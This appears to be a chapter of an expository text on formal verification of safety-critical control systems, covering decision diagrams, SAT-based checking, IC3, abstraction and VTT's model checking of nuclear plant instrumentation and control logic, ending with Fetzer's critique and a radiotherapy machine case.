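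### What undecidability does not rule out

An undecidable problem always concerns infinitely many systems. For a single controller, the answer is either "safe" or "unsafe", and Turing's proof does not rule out finding out which. The doubling program, for example, uses two unbounded counters, but we can easily prove that it never stops with an odd number in b. The condition "b is odd at instruction 3 and even everywhere else" holds at the start, and all four rules preserve it.

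We can also prove that the doubling program always stops. Rushby and Crow suggest proving such claims by finding a quantity that decreases with every firing and cannot decrease forever. Here the quantity is 3a + 1 at instruction 1, 3a + 3 at instruction 2, 3a + 2 at instruction 3, and 0 once the program stops. It falls by 1 each time a rule fires, so it equals the number of firings left, which is 7 when a starts at 2.

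An online collaboration has settled the halting question for a much larger set of programs, consisting of 181,385,789 Turing machines with five states, all starting on a blank tape. Blanchard, Deka and colleagues (2025), in *Turing machines deciders, part I*, describe programs that examine a Turing machine and answer "halt", "nonhalt" or "unknown". In July 2024, after two years of work, the collaboration completed a proof, checked in Coq, that any of these five-state machines that runs for more than 47,176,870 steps never stops. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) lists the result for every machine and the method that settled it. No algorithm can compute such a limit for every number of states, because that algorithm would solve the halting problem. But a verification tool can follow the same approach, always finishing and never giving a wrong answer, provided that it sometimes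 answers "unknown".

Undecidability also depends on unlimited memory, which no physical computer has. Once the counters have an upper limit, a search must end, but state explosion can still make it impractical. The doubling program has four instructions, counting the stop, so with two 32-bit counters it has 2⁶⁶ possible states. Checking them at a billion per second would take more than 2,300 years.

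Limiting the controller's memory makes only the controller finite. If the plant model includes an exact temperature, the combined system has infinitely many states, and checking it may still be undecidable. Checking can be undecidable even for a finite system if the requirement or the rules refer to what several agents know and the agents remember everything they have observed.

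## How do tools represent sets of states too large to list?

A symbolic representation is a formula or data structure that stands for a set of states without listing them. The smallest markings of a Petri net and the regions of a timed automaton each stand for many states, and tools can use formulas over on/off variables in a similar way. For example, the condition i = 0 describes four of the toy reactor's eight states. If the controller had 40 more flags, the same condition would describe about 4.4 trillion states.

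To search layer by layer, a tool only has to combine two sets, work out which states come one step later, detect when the set of states found so far has stopped growing, and check whether that set contains an unsafe state. If the representation stays small and these operations are fast, it doesn't matter how many states the sets contain.

### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram represents a set as a series of yes-or-no tests. Suppose two bits a and b hold the toy's temperature, so that t = 2a + b. With a working switch, the reachable states are all except (3,0), and this diagram represents them:

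| Test | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a | in the set | test b |
| b | in the set | test i |
| i | not in the set | in the set |

The diagram has five nodes, three for the tests and two for the possible results. In *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986), Bryant requires every path to test the variables in the same order. He also merges identical parts of the diagram and removes any test whose answers both lead to the same place. He proved that each set then has exactly one diagram for a given order, so a tool can check whether two sets are equal by comparing their diagrams. The diagram of an empty set is always a single node.

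To intersect two sets, the tool works down both diagrams together and records each pair of nodes it has processed. The work is at most roughly proportional to the product of the numbers of nodes in the two diagrams. Two diagrams of 1,000 nodes each have only a million pairs, even if each diagram represents 10²⁰ states.

Another diagram represents the steps, using two copies of every variable, one for the state before the step and one for the state after it. The tool intersects this diagram with the set X of states found so far and then eliminates the "before" variables. To eliminate a variable, it sets the variable to 0, then to 1, and takes the union of the two results. Once all the "before" variables are gone, the diagram represents post(X), the set of states reachable from X in one step.

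### The order of the tests

The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of its variables. Suppose a controller takes n-bit readings x and y from two sensors, and we want the set of states in which the readings agree. *Symbolic Model Checking with BDDs* (Katoen, 2019) gives the exact size of the diagram for two orders.

If the diagram alternates between the bits of x and y, it only has to record the bit of x it has just tested. Each pair of bits takes three nodes, one for the bit of x and two for the bit of y, so the diagram has 3n + 2 nodes, including the two result nodes. If the diagram tests all of x before any of y, it needs a separate branch for every value of x. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 nodes for x and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 for y, or 3 · 2ⁿ − 1 in total with the two result nodes.

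| Bits per reading | Nodes, alternating order | Nodes, all of x first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 11 |
| 10 | 32 | 3,071 |
| 20 | 62 | 3,145,727 |

Bryant explains the difference by comparing a diagram to a machine that reads the variables one at a time. If the machine has to store b bits about what it has read so far, the diagram must branch to at least 2ᵇ different nodes at that point.

Finding the best order is hard, and Katoen notes that even deciding whether a given order is the best is NP-complete. Tools therefore improve the order by trial and error. One method, sifting, moves a variable through every position, leaves it where the diagram is smallest, and repeats this with other variables until nothing improves. The resulting order is often not the best, but it works well in practice. Bryant found that a person who understands the problem can generally choose a suitable order too.

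For multiplication, no variable order keeps all the diagrams small. Bryant proved that when a circuit multiplies two n-bit numbers, at least one bit of the product needs a diagram with 2^(n/8) or more nodes, whatever the order. This bound is only 256 nodes for 64-bit numbers, but Bryant suspected that the true growth was far worse. In his experiments, no output needed more than 5,000 nodes for numbers of up to 8 bits, but above 10 bits some outputs needed more than 100,000. *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* gives a total of 40,563,945 nodes for a 16-bit multiplier and puts the practical limit at about 100,000. This matters for reactors because their heat output depends on coolant flow multiplied by the coolant's rise in temperature.

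Decision diagrams still allowed model checkers to handle much larger systems. Clarke's EMC could handle up to 100,000 states, while the 1990 paper by Burch and colleagues was titled *Symbolic Model Checking: 10²⁰ States and Beyond*. The 1992 version reports on simple processor pipelines, which are circuits that read two numbers from a small store, combine them and write the result back. With 12-bit numbers, such a pipeline has about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. An 8-bit pipeline with a single operation needed 42,000 nodes to represent its steps, and checking it took about 22 minutes on a workstation of the time.

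The number of nodes in the pipeline's diagram grew only in proportion to the number of bits, because a fixed number of signals passed from one bit position to the next. Burch and colleagues warn that the diagram would quickly become unmanageable if the pipeline could also multiply.

### Looking for a fault of limited length

Bounded model checking avoids building the set of reachable states. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) replaced decision diagrams with SAT solvers, programs that search for on/off values of variables to make a formula true. The tool writes a formula that is true exactly when a run of k steps ends in an unsafe state, and the solver searches for values that satisfy it.

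For the toy reactor, let Step(t, i, h, s, t′, i′) mean that the reactor's two rules lead from (t, i) to (t′, i′) when the inputs are h and s. With ∧ for "and", the formula for a breach after three steps is:

t₀ = 0 ∧ i₀ = 0 ∧ Step(t₀, i₀, h₁, s₁, t₁, i₁) ∧ Step(t₁, i₁, h₂, s₂, t₂, i₂) ∧ Step(t₂, i₂, h₃, s₃, t₃, i₃) ∧ t₃ = 3

If each temperature takes two bits, this formula has 18 on/off variables, 12 for the four states and 6 for the inputs. It has six solutions, one for each input sequence that ends in a breach. The corresponding formulas for zero, one and two steps have no solution, because the temperature rises by at most one per step.

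The formula for k steps contains k copies of Step, so its length grows only linearly with k. This avoids the sudden growth of decision diagrams, but the solver may still take impractically long in the worst case.

If the solver finds no fault within k steps, there could still be one at step k + 1. Suppose a time lock disables the toy reactor's switch for the first 60 steps. The earliest possible breach is then at step 62, so a bounded check of 61 steps would miss it. This breach happens if the reactor is at temperature 1 when the lock opens, the operator presses the switch at step 61 just as more heat arrives, and another burst of heat follows.

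The check proves safety only if every reachable state can be reached within k steps. Three steps are enough for the original toy example, but the n rules that count in binary need 2ⁿ − 1.

### Induction over several steps

SAT solvers can also prove that a system is safe for runs of any length. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, describe a method now known as k-induction, which extends ordinary induction from one state to several. It succeeds if both of these statements are true:

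- The first k states of every run are safe.
- Whenever k safe states follow one another, every possible next state is also safe.

With k = 1, k-induction is the usual test for an inductive invariant. A larger k makes the inductive step easier to prove because it lets us assume that the property held in more of the preceding states.

In the toy with a disconnected switch, ordinary induction fails to prove that t is at most 2 because of the state (2,1), as before. With k = 2, induction fails because of the sequence (1,1), (2,1), (3,1). With k = 3, the solver finds (2,1), (2,1), (2,1), (3,1), in which the reactor stays in the same state for two steps without heat. Sequences like this exist for every k, so a larger k doesn't help.

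Sheeran and colleagues therefore require all the states in the sequence to be different. This is valid because a shortest run to an unsafe state never visits the same state twice. The proof then succeeds at k = 3. When the switch is disconnected, the only state that leads to (1,1) is (1,1) itself, so there can't be three different safe states in a row before a breach.

The method now succeeds eventually on every safe system with finitely many states, but k may have to be very large. Suppose the toy also has a clock that repeatedly counts from 0 to 59, one number per step. The clock doesn't affect the temperature, but (2,1) at one clock reading is a different state from (2,1) at the next. The solver can therefore find a sequence that spends 60 steps in (1,1) and 60 in (2,1) before the breach, without repeating a state. The proof succeeds only at k = 121, and requiring the states to differ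 takes more than 7,000 pairwise comparisons. If the clock kept counting up without limit instead of restarting, the proof would never succeed.

Sheeran and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find that most of their examples needed relatively few steps. They had used the method in several industrial projects, including checks of circuit designs at the chip maker Xilinx. But they expected some systems to need too many steps for the method to handle.

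### IC3

In the toy example with the clock, adding the condition i = 0 would have made ordinary induction succeed immediately. Bradley's IC3 algorithm, also called property directed reachability (PDR), looks for such conditions automatically.

IC3 keeps a list of sets F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, which it calls frames. Frame Fⱼ is an over-approximation of the states reachable in at most j steps, so it contains all of them and perhaps others. TU Graz (2022) lists the conditions that the frames must satisfy:

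- F₀ contains all the initial states.
- Each frame contains the one before it.
- No frame contains an unsafe state.
- Every step from a state in Fⱼ leads to a state in Fⱼ₊₁.

If two neighbouring frames are equal, every step from a state in that frame leads to a state in the same frame. The frame is then an inductive invariant that excludes the unsafe states, so the system is safe.

For the toy with a disconnected switch, the algorithm can proceed like this:

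1. F₀ contains only (0,0), and F₁ starts as "t is at most 2".
2. The solver looks for a state in F₁ that can lead to a breach and finds (2,1).
3. No step from F₀ leads to (2,1), so the tool can exclude it from F₁. To exclude other states at the same time, the tool looks for a simpler condition that holds initially, rules out (2,1), and remains true after every step from F₁. It finds i = 0 and adds this condition to F₁.
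4. No state in F₁ can now lead to a breach. The tool starts F₂ as "t is at most 2" and checks which conditions it can carry over from F₁. The condition i = 0 carries over, so F₁ and F₂ are equal and the proof is complete.

With a working switch, the condition i = 0 doesn't remain true. The tool can still exclude (2,1) from F₁, because the reactor can't get there in one step, but it finds (2,1) again in F₂. This time the solver finds that (1,0) leads to (2,1) and that the initial state leads to (1,0), so the tool returns the counterexample (0,0), (1,0), (2,1), (3,1).

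Each of these solver queries concerns only one step, so the formulas don't get longer as the runs do. In *IC3*, Somenzi and Bradley describe the proof as a sequence of small, relatively easy lemmas. According to Bradley, IC3 proved to be among the best SAT-based safety checkers, and many implementations followed.

IC3 can still fail badly on simple systems because it stores each frame as a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several on/off conditions to be true. Suppose 20 flags all start at 0, each step flips any two of them, and the only unsafe state is the one where only the first flag is 1. The number of flags set to 1 is always even, so the system is safe.

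The invariant must exclude all 524,288 states with an odd number of raised flags, since any of them can lead to the unsafe state. A clause that excludes two or more states always excludes at least one with an even number of raised flags, which the invariant must include because it is reachable. So IC3 needs a separate clause for each of the 524,288 states. A decision diagram for the same set has 41 nodes.

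Other systems are easier for IC3 than for decision diagrams. If a controller contains a multiplication unrelated to the rods, the diagram of its steps may be too large to build, but a solver may still be able to prove that i = 0 stays true without computing the product. So it makes sense to try several methods on the same controller.

### Letting a language model guess

A proof's validity doesn't depend on where its invariant came from. An engineer or a language model can propose one, and a solver can then check it. A bad proposal wastes time but can't produce a false proof, as long as the solver works correctly and the formulas describe the right system.

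The tool can discard wrong proposals and keep the rest. Suppose a language model proposes three conditions for the toy with a disconnected switch: t is at most 1, t is at most 2, and i = 0. The solver assumes all three and finds that (1,0) can lead to (2,0), which violates the first. The tool drops that condition and tries again with the other two, which together are inductive. This procedure never drops a condition that belongs to an inductive combination of the proposals, because the solver still assumes the other conditions in that combination when it checks this one.

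A proposed invariant doesn't have to be a list of clauses. For the system with 20 flags, a person or a language model might well think of the short condition "the number of raised flags is even", and a solver can easily check it. Guessing is less useful when the requirement holds for no simple reason, and it can't help when the system's shortest invariant is too long to write down.

### Leaving out details and restoring them

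An abstraction leaves out part of a system's state and allows the missing part to have any value. It includes every run of the original system and perhaps others, so if the abstraction is safe, the original is too.

In *Model Checking Large Software Specifications*, Chan, Anderson and colleagues (1998) used abstraction on TCAS II, a system that helps airliners avoid collisions. Its specification included nonlinear arithmetic, which decision diagrams handle badly, so they let the results of those calculations take arbitrary values in the model. This helped them check several properties, some of them safety-critical, on a large part of a preliminary version of the specification. An engineer can also merge values when the difference between them doesn't matter. In one small example, Chan and colleagues note that five values could replace an altitude range of 0 to 20,000.

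The drawback of abstraction is that it can cause false alarms. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement uses each false alarm to decide which detail to restore:

1. Build a coarse abstraction of the system.
2. Search the abstraction. If it has no unsafe run, report that the original system is safe.
3. Otherwise, try to follow the unsafe run in the original system. If this works, report a real fault.
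4. If it doesn't work, find where the two runs separate, add a detail that distinguishes them, and return to instruction 2.

Suppose the toy has a disconnected switch and an unlimited step counter, and that heat arrives on all but every tenth step. Because the counter now affects the temperature, the tool can't delete the counter as irrelevant. The first abstraction keeps only the temperature and allows heat at any time. As with the earlier model that left out the flag, a search finds the unsafe run 0, 1, 2, 3.

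The real run reaches (2,0), where the rods go in, but the abstraction doesn't distinguish this state from (2,1), which can lead to a breach. The tool therefore restores the flag. The new abstraction has three reachable states, (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0), all of them safe. This removes the false alarm and proves the original system safe, even though that system has infinitely many states and the abstraction still omits the counter.

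The process may also go on forever. Suppose the earlier counter that moves up or down by 2 has no limits, and 7 is unsafe. A tool that excludes one value at a time might exclude 5 and 9, then 3 and 11, and so on. Adding "the counter is even" would let it finish immediately.

### Using order, symmetry and separate components

Ten independent pumps can start in 3,628,800 different orders, which pass through 1,024 combinations of running and stopped pumps. Partial-order reduction explores only one order when the order makes no difference, so here it visits 11 combinations. The tool must make sure the skipped states don't matter to the requirement. If pump 2 must never run while pump 1 is off, for example, exploring only the order 1, 2, 3, … would miss every violation.

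If conflict resolution depends on recency, the order in which two rules fire may change which rule fires later, even if the two test and change different facts. When it does, the reduction is invalid, although the rules can seem as independent as the pumps.

Symmetry reduction treats two states as equivalent if swapping identical parts turns one into the other. Ten sensors, each working, stuck high or stuck low, have 59,049 possible combinations. If the controller takes a majority vote, only the number of sensors in each condition matters, which leaves 66 possibilities. The reduction doesn't apply if the controller gives one sensor priority over the others.

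Pelánek measured how much memory such reductions need compared with a full search that stores states one by one. Partial-order reduction needed 5% to 90% of the memory but worked only on some models. Symmetry reduction usually needed 8% to 50%, but only a few models were symmetric enough to use it. Dead variable reduction, which ignores values the program will never use again, worked on nearly all models and usually needed 10% to 90%. Pelánek also reviewed more than 100 research papers and found that the largest savings often came from poor experiments, such as tests on toy models.

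Assume-guarantee reasoning checks components separately, which works well if each depends on few details of the others. In the toy example, the rods prevent a breach provided that the flag is never up when the temperature is 2. We can prove this without modelling how the flag works, and then check separately that the rest of the controller meets the condition. If two components have a million states each, the full system may have a trillion, but two separate checks cover only about two million. But finding the right condition can take as much insight as finding an inductive invariant.

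Sometimes the proof for each component assumes that the other meets its condition. This circular reasoning is valid for safety properties if each component meets its condition at any step where the other has met its own at every earlier step, since both conditions then follow by induction. The reasoning can fail for liveness properties. For example, if each of two pumps is certain to start if the other does, we can't conclude that either will start, because both statements are also true when neither ever does.

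### Why the worst case remains

No representation can be compact for every set of states. Ten on/off variables give 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of states. A list of 1,024 yes-or-no entries, one per state, can represent any of these sets. But there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁴ descriptions shorter than 1,004 bits, so fewer than one set in a million has a description even 2% shorter than the list. Decision diagrams have the same limitation. Katoen reports that for almost all functions of n variables, the number of nodes grows at least in proportion to 2ⁿ/n, even with the best variable order.

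Describing the steps compactly as a decision diagram doesn't remove the difficulty either, because deciding from that description whether one state can reach another is PSPACE-complete. Burch and colleagues say that decision diagrams help only as a heuristic and do not improve the worst case.

Real designs are often much easier. In the pipelines, the circuit's regular structure kept the diagrams small. Bryant found that, apart from multiplication, functions that need a huge diagram in every variable order seldom arise in digital logic. Invariants can also be short. An engineer usually has a reason to believe that a design is safe, and if that reason is correct and simple, it may provide most of the invariant.

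Much of this evidence comes from circuits, and a rule base may have less structure. In a circuit that adds two numbers, each bit position receives only a carry from the one before. In a rule base, any rule may test any fact, so there may be no order that keeps related facts close together. Engineers can divide the rules into groups that share only a few facts, which can make it easier to check the whole rule base or each group separately.

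## What has exhaustive checking found in real reactor control systems, and what did it leave out?

VTT, a research company owned by the Finnish state, has used model checking on nuclear plant control systems since 2008. These systems are simpler than the expert systems of the 1980s. Their logic is a fixed diagram of small blocks, with no inference engine, working memory or conflict resolution, so VTT's success with them doesn't guarantee success with a large rule base.

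### Logic made of blocks

Engineers call these systems instrumentation and control, or I&C. They draw the logic as a function block diagram, in which lines carry signals from one block to the next. Some blocks compare a measurement with a limit, and others combine yes-or-no signals with AND or OR. A memory block stays on after its input turns off, until another signal resets it. A delay block waits before passing a signal on, and a pulse block turns its output on for a set time. The system runs through the whole diagram once per processing cycle.

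The state of such a system consists of its memory blocks, its timers and any signals that loop back to an earlier block. The original toy reactor is close to this kind of system, and its inhibit flag corresponds to a memory block.

Reactor safety systems contain several copies of the same logic. *Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation* (Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman, 2021) describes the protection system proposed for a US version of the EPR, a European pressurized-water reactor. The system has four divisions in separate buildings. Each division compares its own measurements with the limits and sends the results to all four. Each then votes on the results it has received. The system has to work even if any single component fails. In Finland, the most critical systems must tolerate such a failure even while another component is out for repair. Every signal carries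 a validity status, so that a voting block can ignore a sensor that has reported a fault.

### How VTT checks a design

*Model-checking I&C logics* (Pakonen, 2021) describes three nuclear projects. VTT checked selected functions of the new Olkiluoto 3 reactor for the Finnish regulator STUK. It checked the digital systems that replaced older equipment at the two Loviisa reactors for the utility Fortum. It also checked the early functional design of Hanhikivi 1, a plant planned by another utility, Fennovoima. More recently, VTT has worked on the renewal of the control systems at Olkiluoto 1 and 2, the subject of *Formal Safety Assessment Methods in Olkiluoto 1&2 NPP I&C Renewal Project DIMA* (2025).

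An analyst first writes a model of each type of block in the input language of NuSMV, a free symbolic model checker. Suppliers often keep their blocks' source code secret, so the analyst usually works from the user manual. To catch mistakes, two analysts can model the same block independently and check that both versions behave identically. The analyst then copies the diagram into MODCHK, a graphical tool, and writes the requirements as temporal formulas.

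If NuSMV finds a violation, MODCHK animates the counterexample on the diagram. If the cause is a mistake in the model or the formula, the analyst corrects it and tries again. The analyst reports a design issue only if a close reading of the documents leaves no other explanation. Running NuSMV is the only fully automatic part of the process.

By 2020, VTT had found 66 confirmed design issues in these nuclear projects. Pakonen's doctoral thesis, *Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics* (2025), reports a total of more than a hundred, including issues in railway systems. Some of the issues led to redesigns, including changes to the supplier's designs for the reactor trip and power control systems at Loviisa.

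VTT judged that the possible consequences of the 66 issues ranged from a failed periodic test to the loss of a safety function. Pakonen and colleagues stress that an issue may be purely theoretical, because another system or the physics of the plant may prevent the scenario. Most of the designs had already been through testing or other checks, so the issues show that conventional methods had missed faults.

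### Commands without a reason

Of the 57 issues VTT had found by 2019, 21 could cause spurious actuation, meaning the system acts when it doesn't need to. A safety system that closes a valve at the wrong time can make an accident harder to control. In 16 of the 21, the command started without a valid reason, and in the other five it started for a valid reason but continued after that reason had gone.

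Engineers can easily forget to check for such commands. Suppose a valve must open whenever the pressure is high. The obvious formula is G(request → response), where G means "at every moment", but a valve that is always open satisfies it. The analyst therefore also needs something like G(response → O request), where O means "now or at some earlier moment". This formula forbids opening the valve before the first request, but after that it allows the valve to open at any time without a new one. Ruling that out takes a longer formula that requires a new request since the last response ended.

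One of the 21 issues involved a controller that stores the current measurement when an operator switches it on, then uses that value as its target. After a restart, the measurements may be invalid for a moment, and the block that selects among them outputs a default value of zero. If the operator switches the controller on in the same cycle that the measurements become valid, the memory keeps the zero from the previous cycle. The controller then sends a "close" command to bring the measurement down to zero.

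The original model had 73 blocks, but only five are needed to reproduce the fault. Finding it by testing would require a restart with invalid measurements and two unrelated events in the same processing cycle. The analyst found the fault while checking how the controller selected its target, not while looking for spurious actuation.

All 21 designs contained a memory block, a delay block or both. These blocks make a diagram harder to review by eye, because a reader can't work out the outputs from the present inputs alone.

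### From thousands of states to 10⁶¹

Pakonen, in *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking*, presents 22 faults from industrial projects, with details changed to hide their origin. The sizes below are those of the original models:

| Fault | Blocks | Reachable states |
|---|---|---|
| A valve stays open after the pressure returns to normal | 6 | 3,940 |
| Three redundant subsystems are inhibited at once | 49 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ |
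| Several channels are inhibited when operators turn their switches together | 118 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| An actuator receives contradictory start and stop commands | 156 | 3.3 × 10³⁸ |
| A "close" command keeps switching on and off | 152 | 2.6 × 10⁶¹ |

The six-block example shows that even a small diagram can be hard to understand. The valve should open when the pressure is high and certain process conditions hold, and close when the pressure returns to normal. A pulse block sends the "close" command for ten seconds whenever the pressure drops back. If the pressure rises briefly while the conditions don't hold, its return to normal starts a ten-second pulse. If the pressure then rises again with the conditions satisfied, the valve opens. But if the pressure returns to normal before the first pulse ends, the pulse block doesn't respond to the second drop, and the valve stays open.

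In *Oops! Examples of I&C design issues detected with model checking* (Pakonen, 2021), NuSMV finds this fault in 0.17 seconds and takes only 5.1 seconds on the example with 3.3 × 10³⁸ states. The number of states is a poor guide to how long a symbolic check takes. Pakonen and colleagues report that one model with 3.12 × 10⁵⁹ reachable states took less than two seconds per requirement, while another with 1.75 × 10²⁰ took more than a minute for some requirements.

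The analyst used bounded model checking for the largest example in the table. The formula forbids a pattern only six cycles long, in which the "close" command goes on and off three times. A bounded check can find a fault this short no matter how many states the model has.

### Three switches

The example with three redundant subsystems resembles the toy reactor's problem. Each subsystem has its own switch that lets an operator inhibit it, meaning disconnect it from the process, for testing or maintenance. The logic is supposed to allow this for only one subsystem at a time, because the others must be able to act if something goes wrong.

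NuSMV found a run in which the operator inhibits all three:

| Step | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 | Inhibited subsystems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | off | off | off | none |
| 1 | on | off | off | 1 |
| 2 | off | on | off | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | off | off | on | 1, 2 and 3 |

At step 2, the operator releases switch 1 and turns on switch 2 in the same processing cycle. Only one switch is on, so the logic allows the new inhibition. Subsystem 1 also stays inhibited, because the logic keeps inhibitions in memory. The same happens at step 3 with switches 2 and 3. By the end, all three subsystems are disconnected from the process, even though two switches were never on together.

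The timing has to be exact, because if switch 2 came on even one cycle before switch 1 went off, two switches would be active at once, which the logic was designed to block. A person turning switches by hand would have to be very unlucky to hit the right cycle twice in a row, and a tester would be unlikely to try it. The model checker checks this sequence along with all the others because the model allows every combination of switch positions at every step.

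The example with several channels has a related fault. Each channel sends a signal to the others when it is inhibited, but the signal arrives one cycle later. If operators turn several switches in the same cycle, every channel accepts its own inhibition before it receives the others' signals.

These cases are typical of what testing missed. About a third of the 66 issues depended on millisecond timing, and in more than a quarter, operators or maintenance staff did something ill-advised or at a bad moment. STUK has said that test fields and plant simulators allow only limited testing of combinations of signals and timing. Testers also tend to check that a system does its job, so they have less reason to try an odd sequence that should have no effect.

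We can't tell from the figures how model checking would compare with an equal amount of extra testing. VTT usually looked at designs after other engineers had removed the easier faults, so the remaining ones probably look stranger than a typical design error. But to find them, a tester with more time would still have to think of the right sequence or hit on it by chance.

### Broken hardware and late messages

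All of these checks assumed that the hardware works perfectly. A check can show whether the logic tolerates a hardware failure only if the model includes that failure. Earlier models that gave every processor and communication link its own ways of failing took far too long to check.

Buzhinsky and Pakonen (2019), in *Model-Checking Detailed Fault-Tolerant Nuclear Power Plant Safety Functions*, used symmetry to make the problem smaller. Suppose four identical divisions vote, and we want to know whether a healthy division still gives the right command when another fails. We need to model the vote in only one healthy division, and we can choose any one of the others to fail. In the failing division, any signal may take any value at any step, whether or not it is flagged as faulty. This covers every way the hardware could fail, including some that are probably impossible.

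The symmetry must be proved, so Buzhinsky and Pakonen run two copies of the voting logic side by side, rearrange the inputs of one copy and check that the outputs always agree. With four divisions, the inputs can be rearranged in 23 ways, and the checks take a few seconds.

The test case was a partly fictitious protection system based on the US EPR. When nothing has failed, the control rods go in only if at least two divisions have had measurements beyond the limits. If one division is failing, one such measurement is enough, because the failing division can supply the other vote. A more detailed check proved that this measurement always comes from a working division, so there is still a real reason to shut the reactor down.

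In their 2021 study, Pakonen and colleagues added a single failure to each of 13 models from industrial projects. The average checking time rose by at most 16.3 seconds, and for some models it fell. These times are encouraging, but the study left out the most complex functions, and adding the failures revealed no new design issues.

Late messages made checking much harder. The divisions run on separate computers, so one may receive a measurement several cycles after another. When Buzhinsky and Pakonen added such delays, full checks with decision diagrams often failed to finish within ten minutes. Bounded checks of up to 20 steps always finished. The longest counterexample they returned had 14 steps, and their results never conflicted with those of a full check that finished. This suggests that 20 steps are enough for this system, but doesn't prove it.

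Bounded checking can't handle branching-time requirements like the one that a signal can always change again, whatever has happened so far. These requirements needed full checks, many of which were still unfinished after an hour.

### Real numbers, separate parts and human hands

NuSMV works with whole numbers and discrete time steps, so an analyst replaces a temperature with a few representative values. This substitution is harder when the logic stores measurements and calculates with them.

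In one of Pakonen's examples, the control logic compares an adjusted measurement with an allowed level. The adjustment uses a stored ratio that the logic corrects over time. After a restart, this ratio stays at zero for at least ten seconds. During that time the adjusted measurement is also zero, so the protective function can't start, however high the real measurement is. Pakonen checked this logic with nuXmv, a successor to NuSMV that can handle real-valued variables. In VTT's experiments, nuXmv outperformed NuSMV on this kind of logic, but it doesn't support some useful types of requirement for models with infinitely many states.

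Checking components separately can also help with large systems. According to Pakonen's thesis, the newer methods, including this one, have found faults in logic that VTT had considered too complex to check. A separate check of this kind also led to the fault with 2.6 × 10⁶¹ states. The check revealed a related problem, which prompted the analyst to ask whether the "close" command could oscillate. It does if the operator keeps the command on after the valve has reached its lower limit.

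Pakonen published this example and another in *Considerations on operator behavior modeling in I&C system model checking* (2026). In the other example, an operator who gives a quick series of back-and-forth commands can leave the signal DONE permanently stuck on. Pakonen found this with the formula AG EF ¬DONE, which requires that DONE can still turn off from every reachable state.

Deciding which operator actions to allow is a difficult part of modelling. If the operator may press anything at any moment, the check covers every possible mistake, but it also produces counterexamples that nobody at the plant would take seriously. If the model excludes some actions, a design may pass only because of that restriction. In one example, Pakonen assumed that the buttons for two control modes never come on in the same cycle. NuSMV still found a way to activate both modes. The operator selects mode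 A, and a limit signal then switches it off. In the cycle when that signal clears, the operator selects mode B without having released the button for mode A. Also assuming that the operator releases one button before pressing the other would have hidden this fault.

### Physics, code and requirements

VTT's models usually leave out the plant, so the measurements are free inputs that can take any allowed value at each step, even if no real reactor could produce them. In 14 of the 66 issues, the counterexample needed a physically unlikely combination of measurements or an unlikely jump in one of them. For example, one function was supposed to start when a variable fell below 10 and stop when it fell below 8. If the variable dropped from above 10 to below 8 within a single cycle, the function never started.

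Such a model over-approximates the real plant, so a proof that the logic never sends contradictory commands also holds for the plant if the rest of the model is right. But engineers can't use a model without physics to prove that the temperature stays below its safety limit. If the toy's temperature could take any value at each step, it could jump straight to 3, whatever the rods did. VTT's checks cover whether the system sends the right commands, and engineers need other evidence that these commands keep the reactor safe.

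Adding a plant model would remove many false alarms, but an accurate one is hard to build. Pakonen and colleagues warn that a model with too few behaviours may exclude the scenario that matters, and the check may even take longer.

The models also leave out the software that runs on the machine. VTT checks how the blocks are connected and assumes that each block works as its manual describes. This check would miss an error in a block's source code, in the program generated from the diagram, or in the compiled machine instructions. For systems that use programmable chips instead of software, it would miss an error in the chip's configuration.

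The requirements may also be wrong or incomplete. Specifications seldom include statements as obvious as "the system shall not send contradictory commands", so the analyst has to think of them, because a model checker checks only the requirements it is given. Errors can also go undetected if a wrong formula happens to be true of a wrong model. NuSMV itself may contain errors.

### Can anyone prove that a machine is safe?

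The philosopher James Fetzer argued that proof can never close this gap. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (Communications of the ACM, 1988), he distinguished between a program as an abstract object and a program as something that makes a physical machine behave in a certain way. We can prove theorems about an abstract machine because its rules are true by definition, but a physical machine's behaviour depends on cause and effect, which we can learn about only from experience. Any proof about a real computer therefore needs a premise that no proof can establish, such as "this chip carries out its instructions as described". Fetzer concluded that verification could not guarantee how a program will perform, even in theory.

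Ten computer scientists replied in an angry letter to the same magazine in 1989. They accused Fetzer of misrepresenting the field's aims and feared that his article would discourage people from verifying software on which lives depend. John Dobson and Brian Randell were more sympathetic in *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality* (1989). They thought Fetzer had misunderstood what verification was for, but that the field had invited the misunderstanding by promising more in public than its members believed in private.

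Fetzer was right that a proof about a model can't guarantee what a machine will do. Testing can't either, since a chip that passed every test yesterday may fail today. Neither replaces the other, because testing can exercise the real chip and the compiled program, while a model checker can cover vastly more sequences of inputs, but only in the model.

Fetzer's objection also matters more when NuSMV reports that a requirement holds, because the usefulness of that result depends on whether the model matches the machine. If NuSMV returns a counterexample, engineers can follow the sequence through the original diagram to check whether the design is faulty. The case for VTT's work rests mainly on counterexamples, so the objection does little to weaken it.

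### A proof that includes the machine

If a proof needs premises about physical components, one can at least write them all down and attach evidence to each. Pernsteiner, Loncaric and colleagues (2016) did this in *Investigating safety of a radiotherapy machine using system models with pluggable checkers*, for a machine at the University of Washington Medical Center that treats tumours with a neutron beam. They examined one central requirement, that the beam must turn off during treatment if any machine setting moves outside the patient's prescribed limits, unless the operator has overridden this protection.

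Turning off the beam requires several components to work in sequence. If the treatment couch rotates too far, for instance, a sensor reading goes to the control software, which sends a message over a network to a small industrial computer. That computer signals a hardwired relay, which cuts power to the amplifiers that accelerate the particles. The beam stays on if any of these components fails.

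Pernsteiner and colleagues described each component's behaviour in Alloy, a language for modelling systems, and used its automatic analyser to check that these descriptions together imply the requirement. The analysis covered all sequences of up to ten events, which was enough for every known treatment scenario. They also checked that the model allowed normal treatments, because a model in which nothing can happen satisfies any safety requirement.

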